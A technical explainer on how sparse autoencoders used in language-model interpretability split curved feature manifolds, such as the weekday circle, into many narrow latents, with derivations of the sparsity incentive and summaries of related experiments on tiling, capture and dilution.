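# How sparse autoencoders fragment feature manifolds into many latents

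## What are sparse autoencoders and feature manifolds?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use these dictionaries to find out which properties of a text a language model represents and how it uses them to predict the next word.

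Sparse autoencoders suit properties that are either present or absent. The day of the week, the year of an event and the number of characters so far on a line instead take a range of ordered values. Language models appear to store at least some of these properties as positions along a curve. A sparse autoencoder often represents such a curve with many dictionary entries, each covering only a short stretch. Researchers disagree about how common this fragmentation is and how much it hinders the study of these models.

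### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, so we can describe directions and distances in activation space. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

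A single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer, usually doesn't have a meaning of its own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and these directions are almost at right angles to one another. Because the angles aren't exact, when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. This interference is a small problem if features are rare, since two of them seldom occur together. In one experiment, the network had five features to store and only two dimensions.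 When the features were common, it stored only the two most important. As the features in such experiments became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at less than right angles to one another.

Sparse autoencoders build on the linear representation hypothesis. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, features correspond to directions, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, although researchers still disagree about what exactly should count as one.

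### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of feature directions, one can try to recover the directions from the sums. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, and a dictionary of $M$ entries,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, compares $x$ with $M$ learned patterns and adds an offset to each result. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of those $M$ numbers to zero. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder, on the right, uses the resulting numbers $z_i$ to build the approximation $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

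Each of the $M$ units is a latent. A latent's encoder part determines whether it is active and how strongly ($z_i$). The latent then adds its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by $z_i$, to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", which is confusing here because this report is about how the autoencoder's latents relate to the network's features.

The number of latents, the dictionary width, normally far exceeds the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and the autoencoder needs a reason to prefer one of them. The reason it gets is sparsity, meaning that only a few latents may be active at once. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

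$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction, $S(z)$ penalises the use of many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

Neither part measures whether the latents match the network's features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent at every point of the space, but it would reveal no structure.

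### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The most direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents with a nonzero activation. L0 is hard to train on directly because it changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Early sparse autoencoders instead penalized L1, the sum of the activations' absolute values, which changes continuously and pushes weak activations to zero.

The L1 penalty also pushes strong activations down. Suppose a feature of strength $a$ lies along the decoder direction of one latent, and that direction has length one. If the latent's activation is $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the feature by $\lambda/2$ however strong the feature is, an error called shrinkage. An autoencoder could also avoid the L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by making all its activations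 tiny and its decoder directions correspondingly long. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

The TopK version drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the squared error. L0 is then $k$, which the researcher picks in advance. Gao and colleagues used this design to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage.

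Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, took another route with the JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(u) = u \ \text{ if } u > \theta, \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A ReLU encoder can remove weak false activations only by lowering its offset, which also lowers every genuine activation. JumpReLU autoencoders avoid this by using a separate threshold, and they penalise L0 itself. In the one-feature example, leaving the latent off adds a squared error of $a^2$ to the loss and switching it on adds a fixed $\lambda$, so it is best to switch it on when $a^2 > \lambda$ and set $z$ to exactly $a$. L0 still provides no gradient for the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient within a narrow window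 around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK autoencoders at equal sparsity. Unlike with TopK, the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

Transcoders and crosscoders are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to one part of the network, usually a feed-forward layer, and predicts that part's output from sparse latents. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers, or of several models, from one shared set of latents.

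### Features that trace a curve

All these designs give each latent one fixed direction. This would be ideal if every feature were also a single direction, which is a common form of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged this view in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They clustered the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders for two openly available language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found that the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. If $\alpha$ numbers the days, each day lies at roughly $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$.

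Engels and colleagues do not count a feature with two coordinates as two-dimensional if it splits into simpler features, which can happen in two ways. It splits if its coordinates vary independently, as latitude and longitude might. It also splits if its parts never occur together, as might be true of dog breeds that each have their own direction, because each part is then a separate feature. The weekday circle does not split in either way. Its coordinates constrain each other (a point at the far right of a circle has to be at middle height), and no rotation of the axes divides the days into groups that each need only one coordinate. Real activations meet these definitions only by degrees, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly a candidate can be split instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

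Mistral 7B also uses the circle. It correctly answers 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". When Engels and colleagues replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's in the early layers, the model's answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the layer's entire activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answers only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so finding a circle in a network doesn't prove that the network calculates with it.

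Seven points on a ring, one for each day of the week, could be seven separate features rather than parts of one continuous representation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested checking whether a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favour the continuous view. Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral 7B. The plain names of the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, but "very early on Monday" shifts towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. So the positions between the corners also carry meaning, even if ordinary text seldom uses them.

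The curve or surface that such a feature traces in activation space is a feature manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write an activation as

$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i,$$

where the columns of $S_i$ span a small flat subspace that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is a point within it. For most features $f_i$ is zero on most tokens. When a feature is continuous, $f_i$ moves along a curve or over a surface as the feature's value changes. An ordinary one-direction feature is the special case in which the subspace is a line. "Manifold" has a strict meaning in mathematics, and nobody has shown that real activations satisfy it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the word for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and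 call the choice of name partly a convention and partly a hope.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

A manifold's size can be described by its intrinsic dimension or its embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The weekday circle has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle is enough. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole manifold, which is two for the circle because it lies in a plane. Bhalla and colleagues found colours in Llama 3.1 8B arranged on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate. A bowl has intrinsic dimension two and embedding dimension three. Papers differ in their usage, and Michaud and colleagues use the "dimension" of a feature to mean its embedding dimension.

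The space a manifold occupies can have many more dimensions than the manifold itself. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters on the current line. The count is a single quantity, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but the curve that represents it twists through about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise between using one dimension, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, and using a separate dimension for each of 150 counts, which would take up far too much space.

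For real networks, the embedding dimension depends partly on how much variation one chooses to capture. The figure of six comes from a subspace that holds 95% of the variation in the average activations for each count, and a stricter cut-off would give a higher number. In the same Anthropic post, Olah warns against treating the remaining variation as noise, because it may keep nearby points on the curve far enough apart.

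### Intensity and tiling

A curved feature, like any other, can be strongly or faintly present, so the circle can vary in size. Olah argues that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling, which moves it straight out from the zero point (a constant offset may shift this point). He does not require a feature to have only one dimension. Under the scaling condition, each point on a feature manifold lies on a ray from the zero point. "Tuesday" at half strength is halfway between zero and "Tuesday" at full strength, and the whole circle shrinks towards zero as the strength falls. The angle then represents the day, while distance from zero represents the feature's strength.

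A curved feature can vary in intensity, so it consists of a curve together with all its scalings. If the weekday circle were centred on zero, its scalings would fill a disc. If it sits off to one side, they form a cone. Engels and colleagues suggest a cone for the structures they found in GPT-2, where intensity appears as the radius of the circle. The usual description of a circle as one-dimensional doesn't count intensity as a dimension.

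Every ray of the cone has a fixed meaning and could serve as a direction in a dictionary, but there are infinitely many rays, none a better choice than the others, and an autoencoder has only a finite number of latents. In tiling, it spreads those latents around the curve so that each is active on a limited region. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, the larger dictionaries divided the circle into smaller arcs.

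## Why does a sparsity penalty favour many narrow latents on a curved feature?

A circle lies in a plane, so four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can rebuild every point on it. (Two would be enough if activations could be negative, but a ReLU latent can only add its direction.) A sparsity penalty still favours covering the circle with more latents, say 24, because this lowers the penalty for rebuilding a typical point. The extra latents add nothing to the penalty on tokens where they are off, however many the dictionary contains.

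### The cost of rebuilding a point

With decoder directions of length one, the L1 penalty on a point is the sum of its latents' activations, which equals the length of a path that starts at zero and takes one step along each active direction. A point on the unit circle is at distance 1 from the centre, so the penalty for reconstructing it exactly is at least 1. If the only directions are right, left, up and down, the decoder has to reach the point halfway between right and up by going across and then up, a path of length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to 1.

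A short calculation, which is this report's own, gives the average saving. Let $N$ decoder directions of length one (at least four) stand at equal spacing $\delta = 2\pi/N$ around the unit circle. Take a point at an angle $\varphi$ past one direction, and so at $\delta - \varphi$ before the next. These two neighbours rebuild it exactly with the activations

$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\delta - \varphi)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}, \qquad z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\varphi - \delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}.$$

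The sum is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and rises to $1/\cos(\delta/2)$ halfway between two of them. Averaged over the circle, the L1 cost is

$$\frac{\tan(\delta/2)}{\delta/2}.$$

Suppose instead that only one latent may be active at each point. The best choice is the nearest latent. If it is at an angle $u$ from the point, its best activation is $\cos u$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 u$. The mean squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \sin\delta/(2\delta)$.

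| Latents on the circle | Spacing | Mean L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, one active latent | Lowest mean loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0.182 | 0.1224 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0.050 | 0.1026 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 0.006 | 0.0980 |
| no limit | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.0975 |

As the number of latents $N$ grows, the L1 penalty's excess over 1 and the one-latent error shrink at the same rate. For large $N$, each is close to $\delta^2/12$, which equals $\pi^2/(3N^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts each to about a quarter. Every further doubling reduces them again, but by a smaller amount.

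The last column gives the loss for an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. This loss combines error and penalty at the best trade-off for each point, so it includes the effect of shrinkage. Going from four latents to eight lowers the loss by 16%, and going from eight to 24 lowers it by another 4%. Adding any number of further latents would lower it by at most another half a percent.

The incentive is stronger when the penalty counts active latents. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, an exact reconstruction from two neighbours has a loss of $2\lambda$, while using only the nearest latent has a loss of $\lambda + \sin^2 u$. One latent is therefore better whenever $\sin^2 u < \lambda$, which at $\lambda = 0.1$ means the point is within about 18° of the latent's direction. With only four latents, most points are farther away than that and need two. With 24, every point is within 7.5°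 of a latent's direction, so one is always enough. Going from four latents to 24 lowers the mean loss from 0.173 to 0.106. In a TopK autoencoder, using one latent for the circle instead of two frees one of the $k$ active latents for a different feature.

On surfaces and higher-dimensional manifolds, the excess is likewise proportional to the square of the spacing between latents. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension $D$, halving the spacing takes $2^D$ times as many latents, so $n$ latents have a spacing proportional to $n^{-1/D}$ and an excess proportional to $n^{-2/D}$. To cut the excess to a quarter, an autoencoder needs twice as many latents on a circle, four times as many on a sphere and 64 times as many when $D$ is six. An autoencoder can therefore add many more latents to a manifold of high intrinsic dimension before further latents stop helping.

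### How a ReLU latent comes to cover an arc

So far the calculation has assumed the best possible activations at every point. In a real autoencoder the encoder has to produce them, and each latent has only one weighted sum, one offset and one ReLU to do it with. Suppose that latent $i$ has an encoder pattern of length $g$ pointing at the angle $\varphi_i$, and a negative offset $-b$. At the angle $\theta$ on the unit circle its activation is

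$$z_i(\theta) = \text{ReLU}\big(g\cos(\theta - \varphi_i) - b\big).$$

This is positive only where $\cos(\theta - \varphi_i) > b/g$, so the latent is active on an arc centred on $\varphi_i$ that extends by $\psi = \arccos(b/g)$ to each side. In the plane, the activation threshold is a straight line across the circle, and the latent is active on the arc it cuts off. Without an offset, the line passes through the centre and the latent covers half the circle. An offset of $b = 0.5g$ leaves 60° to each side, and $b = 0.97g$ leaves about 14°. The receptive field is a single short arc even though the encoder cannot compute an angle and the latents do not influence one another.

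Neuroscientists had derived the same shape from an objective with no reconstruction error, so reconstruction is not essential for tiling. Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, wanted to explain neurons such as place cells, which fire when a rodent is at a particular location. Their objective favours similar outputs for similar inputs and outputs with no shared active units for dissimilar inputs, and it forbids negative outputs. For inputs on a ring, they found a solution in which each unit's response is a cosine cut off at a threshold, as in the formula above. On a sphere, the receptive fields become round caps. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), a review of this line of work, describes such tilings as soft clustering, in which an input can belong to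 several clusters to different degrees.

A ReLU latent is active over the right kind of arc, but with more than four latents its activations within that arc are not quite right. In the ideal two-neighbour code, a latent's activation rises to a sharp peak at its own direction and falls to zero at the neighbouring directions. A ReLU latent's activation follows a cosine, so its peak is rounded. Suppose 24 latents have arcs that end at their neighbours' directions and are scaled so that each reconstructs its own direction perfectly. Halfway between two neighbouring directions, both latents are then too active, and the reconstruction lies at distance 1.49 from the centre instead of 1.

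With exactly four latents, the problem disappears. The ideal activation is then $\cos(\theta - \varphi_i)$ wherever that is positive, which is what a ReLU without an offset computes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses the general conditions under which an ordinary ReLU encoder can match the best possible code. These conditions allow at most two latents per dimension, or four in a plane. With more latents, there is generally an amortisation gap, which is the difference between the best code for a dictionary and the code that the encoder produces.

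On the circle, the gap is small enough that the loss still favours tiling. If the 24 arcs extend about 18° to each side, a little past the neighbouring directions, their overlaps largely even out. The reconstruction then stays within 6% of the right point everywhere, and the mean L1 norm is 1.010, compared with the ideal 1.006. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the mean loss is about 0.099, close to the ideal 0.098 and far below the 0.122 of the best four-latent code. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of $\cos(\delta/2)$ and no offset can produce the one-latent code exactly, because only the nearest latent passes the threshold and its activation is the optimal $\cos u$.

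Reconstructions of real activations also appear to be made of local pieces. When Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B with more and more latents, each latent added a roughly straight patch, and the patches gradually covered the curve.

### Autoencoders trained on circles and spheres

The circle experiment by Michaud and colleagues tests whether training finds these solutions, using ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. With 24 latents, the decoder directions were closely spaced around the whole circle. The loss fell gradually as the dictionary grew, though only "slightly" in their description, and did not level off until there were dozens of latents on the circle.

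This is close to what the calculation predicts. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few extra latents. By 24 latents, the remaining improvement is so small that it would be hard to see on a plot or reach by gradient descent, so a plateau in the dozens doesn't mean that the optimal number is that low. The calculation also assumes equal spacing, which training does not impose, and ignores that outside a toy example, each extra latent on the circle leaves one fewer for other features.

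The prediction for higher dimensions is harder to test. Michaud and colleagues also trained autoencoders on hyperspheres, the counterparts of the sphere in more than three dimensions, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 12,000 training steps. On the higher-dimensional hyperspheres, the autoencoders used at least 10,000 latents without a plateau. For dimensions six to eight, the loss fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ between 100 and 10,000 latents. The calculation gives an exponent between 0.25 and 0.4 for an intrinsic dimension between five and eight, which looks like a large disagreement.

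Much of the difference may arise because the exponent $2/D$ describes only the excess, whereas Michaud and colleagues measured the whole loss, most of which no number of latents can remove. If the excess makes up a fraction $f$ of the loss, the slope of the whole loss is about $f \times 2/D$. A slope of 0.05 would then fit an excess of between an eighth and a fifth of the total. But an imperfect encoder or incomplete training could also flatten the curve, so the measurement is evidence of slow, long-lasting gains but does not confirm the exponent.

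### When more latents stop helping

Dorrell shows that the circle is one case of a general property of L1 penalties. He studies dictionary learning, which keeps the loss of an L1 autoencoder but drops the encoder and gives every data point whatever activations minimise the loss. If two latents with different directions are active on a point, a new latent that points straight at it could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, just as the direct path was shorter than the path along the city grid. This holds for every point, so with enough latents, a dictionary with a separate latent for each data point achieves the lowest possible loss.

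Often far fewer latents achieve the same loss. Points on a straight ray from the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ differ only in their distance from the offset, so a single latent can represent them all by varying its activation. Points within $\lambda/2$ of the offset need no latent, because activating one would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$, so his threshold is $\lambda$.) For a small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest loss needs one latent for each ray that has data points beyond the $\lambda/2$ threshold.

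Dorrell tested this on points that form a cross in a plane. The offset settled in the middle, where the four arms meet, and only four of the dictionary's 30 latents became active. A circle also has an embedding dimension of two, and its geometric median is its centre, but each of its points is on a separate ray from that centre. Because these rays point in infinitely many directions, an SAE can use any number of latents on the circle, while it needs only four for the cross.

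Dorrell also derives a rule for when to stop. In the units used here, an extra latent cannot reduce the loss once every point's reconstruction error has a length of at most $\lambda/2$, which is the shrinkage that would remain even with a perfectly aligned latent. Applying the rule to the evenly tiled circle gives an error of

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{\cos(\delta/2)}$$

wherever two neighbours are active. This exceeds the limit by 41% with four latents, by 8% with eight and by 0.9% with 24. It never quite reaches the limit, so a continuous circle always has room for one more latent. A real training set contains a finite number of points, and tiling would have to end at one latent per point at the latest.

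These results concern the lowest possible loss, which training need not reach. Dorrell's proof that training cannot get stuck in a worse solution requires at least $n(n+1)/2$ latents for $n$ data points, a setting he calls unrealistic. He also checked whether a real autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, comes near an optimum. At an optimum, the error measured along the direction of an active latent should equal the theoretical shrinkage. The theory gave a typical value of 2.32, and Dorrell measured 2.38. An optimum also requires that no latent is active only when one particular other latent is active. Among 14 million pairs of frequently active latents, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training, but some pairs violated the condition on French, German and computer code.

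An autoencoder can meet both conditions and still miss the lowest loss, and neither check involved manifolds. On curved features, trained autoencoders can behave differently from what the theory predicts. By Dorrell's argument, tiling should still lower the loss when a feature's intensity varies, because changing the intensity moves a point along its ray without creating new rays. Yet the autoencoders of Michaud and colleagues stopped at about two latents per embedding dimension when intensity varied.

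## When does a sparse autoencoder tile a manifold, and when does it span it with a few latents?

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curved feature by tiling it or by spanning it with a few latents. For example, four latents that span a circle's plane can rebuild the circle at any intensity. Bhalla and colleagues describe both solutions in one framework and test which occurs on artificial manifolds and in Llama 3.1 8B.

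### Capture, shattering and dilution

In subspace capture, one small fixed set of latents represents the whole manifold. For a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ with embedding dimension $m$, Bhalla and colleagues require a set $S$ of at most $m$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } \mathcal{M}.$$

To span a manifold, a sparse autoencoder must use the same few latents to reconstruct every point on it. As $x$ moves along the manifold, the activations of these latents change smoothly and serve as the coordinates of $x$.

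Tiling uses more than $m$ latents, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, different regions of the manifold activate almost disjoint sets of latents, often a single latent each, so a larger manifold needs more latents even if its embedding dimension stays the same. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and neighbouring points share most of them, but no group of $m$ latents accounts for the whole manifold. The total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

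On a circle, the difference depends on the width of the receptive fields. If each of 24 evenly spaced latents is active only where it is the nearest, one latent is active at a time and the circle is shattered. If each arc extends 60° to either side, eight latents are active at every point, which is dilution. The 18° arcs of the previous section fall between the two, with an average of 2.4 latents active.

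*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates dilution with temperatures in Llama. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the manifold, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but you can't tell from either that the model arranges temperatures along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the hardest case to interpret. The latents of a captured manifold act as axes and those of a shattered one mark places, but the latents of a diluted one have no such simple organisation.

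### A guarantee of capture, and its conditions

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from a few conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat subspace of dimension $m$, and $m$ of the decoder directions must span exactly that subspace. The autoencoder must reconstruct every point on the manifold to within some error $\eta$. Finally, no two decoder directions may be too close to parallel. If $\mu$ is the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring its sign, the condition is

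$$\mu < \frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

The $m$ spanning latents then reconstruct the manifold to within a constant multiple of $\eta$.

For a circle the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70° apart. For the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which spans about six dimensions, the limit is 1/11, or about 85°. Neighbouring tiles are much closer than this. With 24 latents on a circle, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine of 0.97. A single such pair anywhere in the dictionary voids the guarantee.

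The theorem therefore cannot predict whether training will lead to capture. It assumes that the spanning latents exist and excludes tiles from the start.

The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the unexplained part of the input. Matching pursuit can assign negative activations, which a ReLU latent cannot have. Without negative activations, reaching every point around zero in $m$ dimensions takes at least $m+1$ directions. Among any $m+1$ directions, at least two have a cosine of at least $1/m$ in absolute value, which is above the theorem's limit whenever $m$ is two or more. The guarantee therefore cannot cover a ReLU autoencoder's reconstruction of a circle centred on zero.

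Moving the decoder's offset could place the whole circle between two latents' directions, so that the two latents could reconstruct it with only positive activations. But both would then have to be active on every token where the feature is absent, to cancel the offset. For a rare feature, this would sacrifice a lot of sparsity, because the two latents would be active on most tokens.

### A benchmark of 48 known manifolds

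To test capture where the manifolds are known, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, centred them on zero, scaled them to the same average size and placed them in randomly oriented subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on these activations, using nine values of $k$ between 3 and 25.

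Their main measure, restricted $R^2$, follows the definition of capture. For each manifold, they take all test vectors that contain it. They then choose $n$ latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose decoder direction explains the most remaining variation in the manifold's true contribution. They set all other activations to zero, decode, and calculate the share of the contribution's total variation that the reconstruction explains. A value near 1 at $n = m$ indicates capture.

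Bhalla and colleagues found that restricted $R^2$ was highest near $k = 4$. It was lower at $k = 3$, the only smaller value they tried, and fell as $k$ grew beyond 4. They describe three regimes. At low $k$, unrelated manifolds share latents. At intermediate $k$, a compact set of latents spans each manifold, and at high $k$, many redundant latents are active at each point. But when they grouped latents that tend to be active together, the groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly at $k$ of about 8 to 16, well above the $k$ at which restricted $R^2$ peaked.

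The number of active latents needed for spanning helps explain the second range. The eight kinds of manifold have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, and four manifolds are present at a time, so an autoencoder needs about 10 or 11 active latents to span all four. At $k = 4$ it has only one for each manifold present, so latents for the same manifold can rarely be active together. At $k = 3$ at least one manifold has no active latent of its own. Groups based on joint activity should therefore be clearest around $k = 10$, as they were.

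A larger $k$ can also lower restricted $R^2$ in two ways. The activations come from mixed inputs, so any response by the chosen latents to the other three manifolds counts as error, and a larger $k$ allows more of these responses. A larger $k$ also lets the autoencoder spread a manifold over more latents, so a fixed number $n$ of them accounts for less of it. Both effects would move the peak below $k = 10$, but the benchmark doesn't measure them separately.

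The measure is also strict for nonnegative latents. On a circle centred on zero, two such latents at right angles explain only half of the variation, and at any other angle they explain at most three quarters. A circle therefore cannot score near 1 at $n = m = 2$, however well the autoencoder spans its plane, but it can at $n = 4$, the largest $n$ that Bhalla and colleagues tried for circles.

Another limitation is that scaling gives every circle and sphere a radius of 1, so their intensity never varies. The six circles started with different radii but end up differing only in orientation.

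### Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues applied the same measure to Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations at layer 19 from prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as "They are {age} years old." for 99 ages. Other prompts varied the day, year, temperature or colour.

They compared five kinds of autoencoder: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analyzed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in Llama's activations, as 16 of the 25 listed configurations do.

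Explained variance rose as Bhalla and colleagues allowed more latents per manifold, and levelled off only well beyond the embedding dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. Individual latents were also active on limited stretches of a manifold, as expected from tiling.

The plateau is good evidence against capture by $m$ latents, but weaker evidence about what happens instead. An autoencoder that spans a subspace with positive and negative versions of each axis already needs $2m$ latents. The published curve also averages over manifolds and designs, and the average could mask a design that captured some of the manifolds. In a real model, the true contribution of a manifold is unknown. For example, prompts with different years also contain different digits, and some of the latents may represent the digits.

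### When intensity varies

Michaud and colleagues found something close to capture when they varied the feature's intensity in their hypersphere experiments, drawing points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from zero instead of placing them all at distance 1. The loss stopped improving at about $2m$ latents, far sooner than on high-dimensional hyperspheres of fixed radius. This happened with both JumpReLU autoencoders and ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty.

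Michaud and colleagues think the latents probably formed a basis with two latents per axis, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. This uses more than the $m$ latents in the formal definition of capture, but it is the same kind of solution. They also think varying intensity is the more realistic case.

The shape of a latent's receptive field suggests why the autoencoders stopped tiling. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the receptive field of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent's offset or threshold fixes how far the boundary is from zero. If the feature becomes stronger, the circle grows while the boundary stays where it is, and the arc that it cuts off widens. If the feature becomes weaker, the circle may not reach the boundary at all. For a ReLU latent with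 an encoder pattern of length $g$ and an offset of $-b$, the arc at intensity $r$ extends to each side by

$$\psi(r) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{b}{g\,r}\right).$$

A latent whose arc extends 18° to each side at intensity 1 is inactive below intensity 0.95, and at intensity 2 its arc extends 62° to each side. Its activation also grows far too quickly with intensity, because a narrow arc requires a large $g$ to produce a useful activation above the boundary. The table gives the average reconstruction length for several encoders that work well at intensity 1. The correct length equals the intensity.

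| Intensity | 24 ReLU latents, 18° arcs | 24 JumpReLU latents, one active at intensity 1 | 4 ReLU latents, no offset | 24 latents, TopK with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 65 | 11 | 2 | 1.99 |

A 5% increase in intensity makes the reconstruction from narrow ReLU tiles more than twice as long as it should be. Training on a range of intensities would produce compromise values instead of these exact ones, but no single offset can keep an arc narrow across a fourfold range of intensities.

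Without offsets, the reconstruction grows in proportion to the intensity, but each latent then covers half the circle. Extra latents also stop reducing the L1 penalty. Suppose that ReLU latents with encoder patterns $w_i$ and no offsets reconstruct every point $x$ in the plane exactly. Each latent responds to $x$ or to $-x$, but not to both. Subtracting the reconstruction of $-x$ from that of $x$ gives

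$$\sum_i (w_i \cdot x)\, d_i = 2x \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \sum_i w_i \cdot d_i = 4.$$

The mean activation of latent $i$ around the unit circle is $\lVert w_i \rVert/\pi$, which is at least $(w_i \cdot d_i)/\pi$ because $d_i$ has length one. The mean L1 norm of the activations is therefore at least $4/\pi$, or about 1.273, for any number of latents. Four latents reach this minimum. In $m$ dimensions, the same argument gives a minimum that $2m$ latents reach, and the loss in the experiments levelled off at $2m$ latents.

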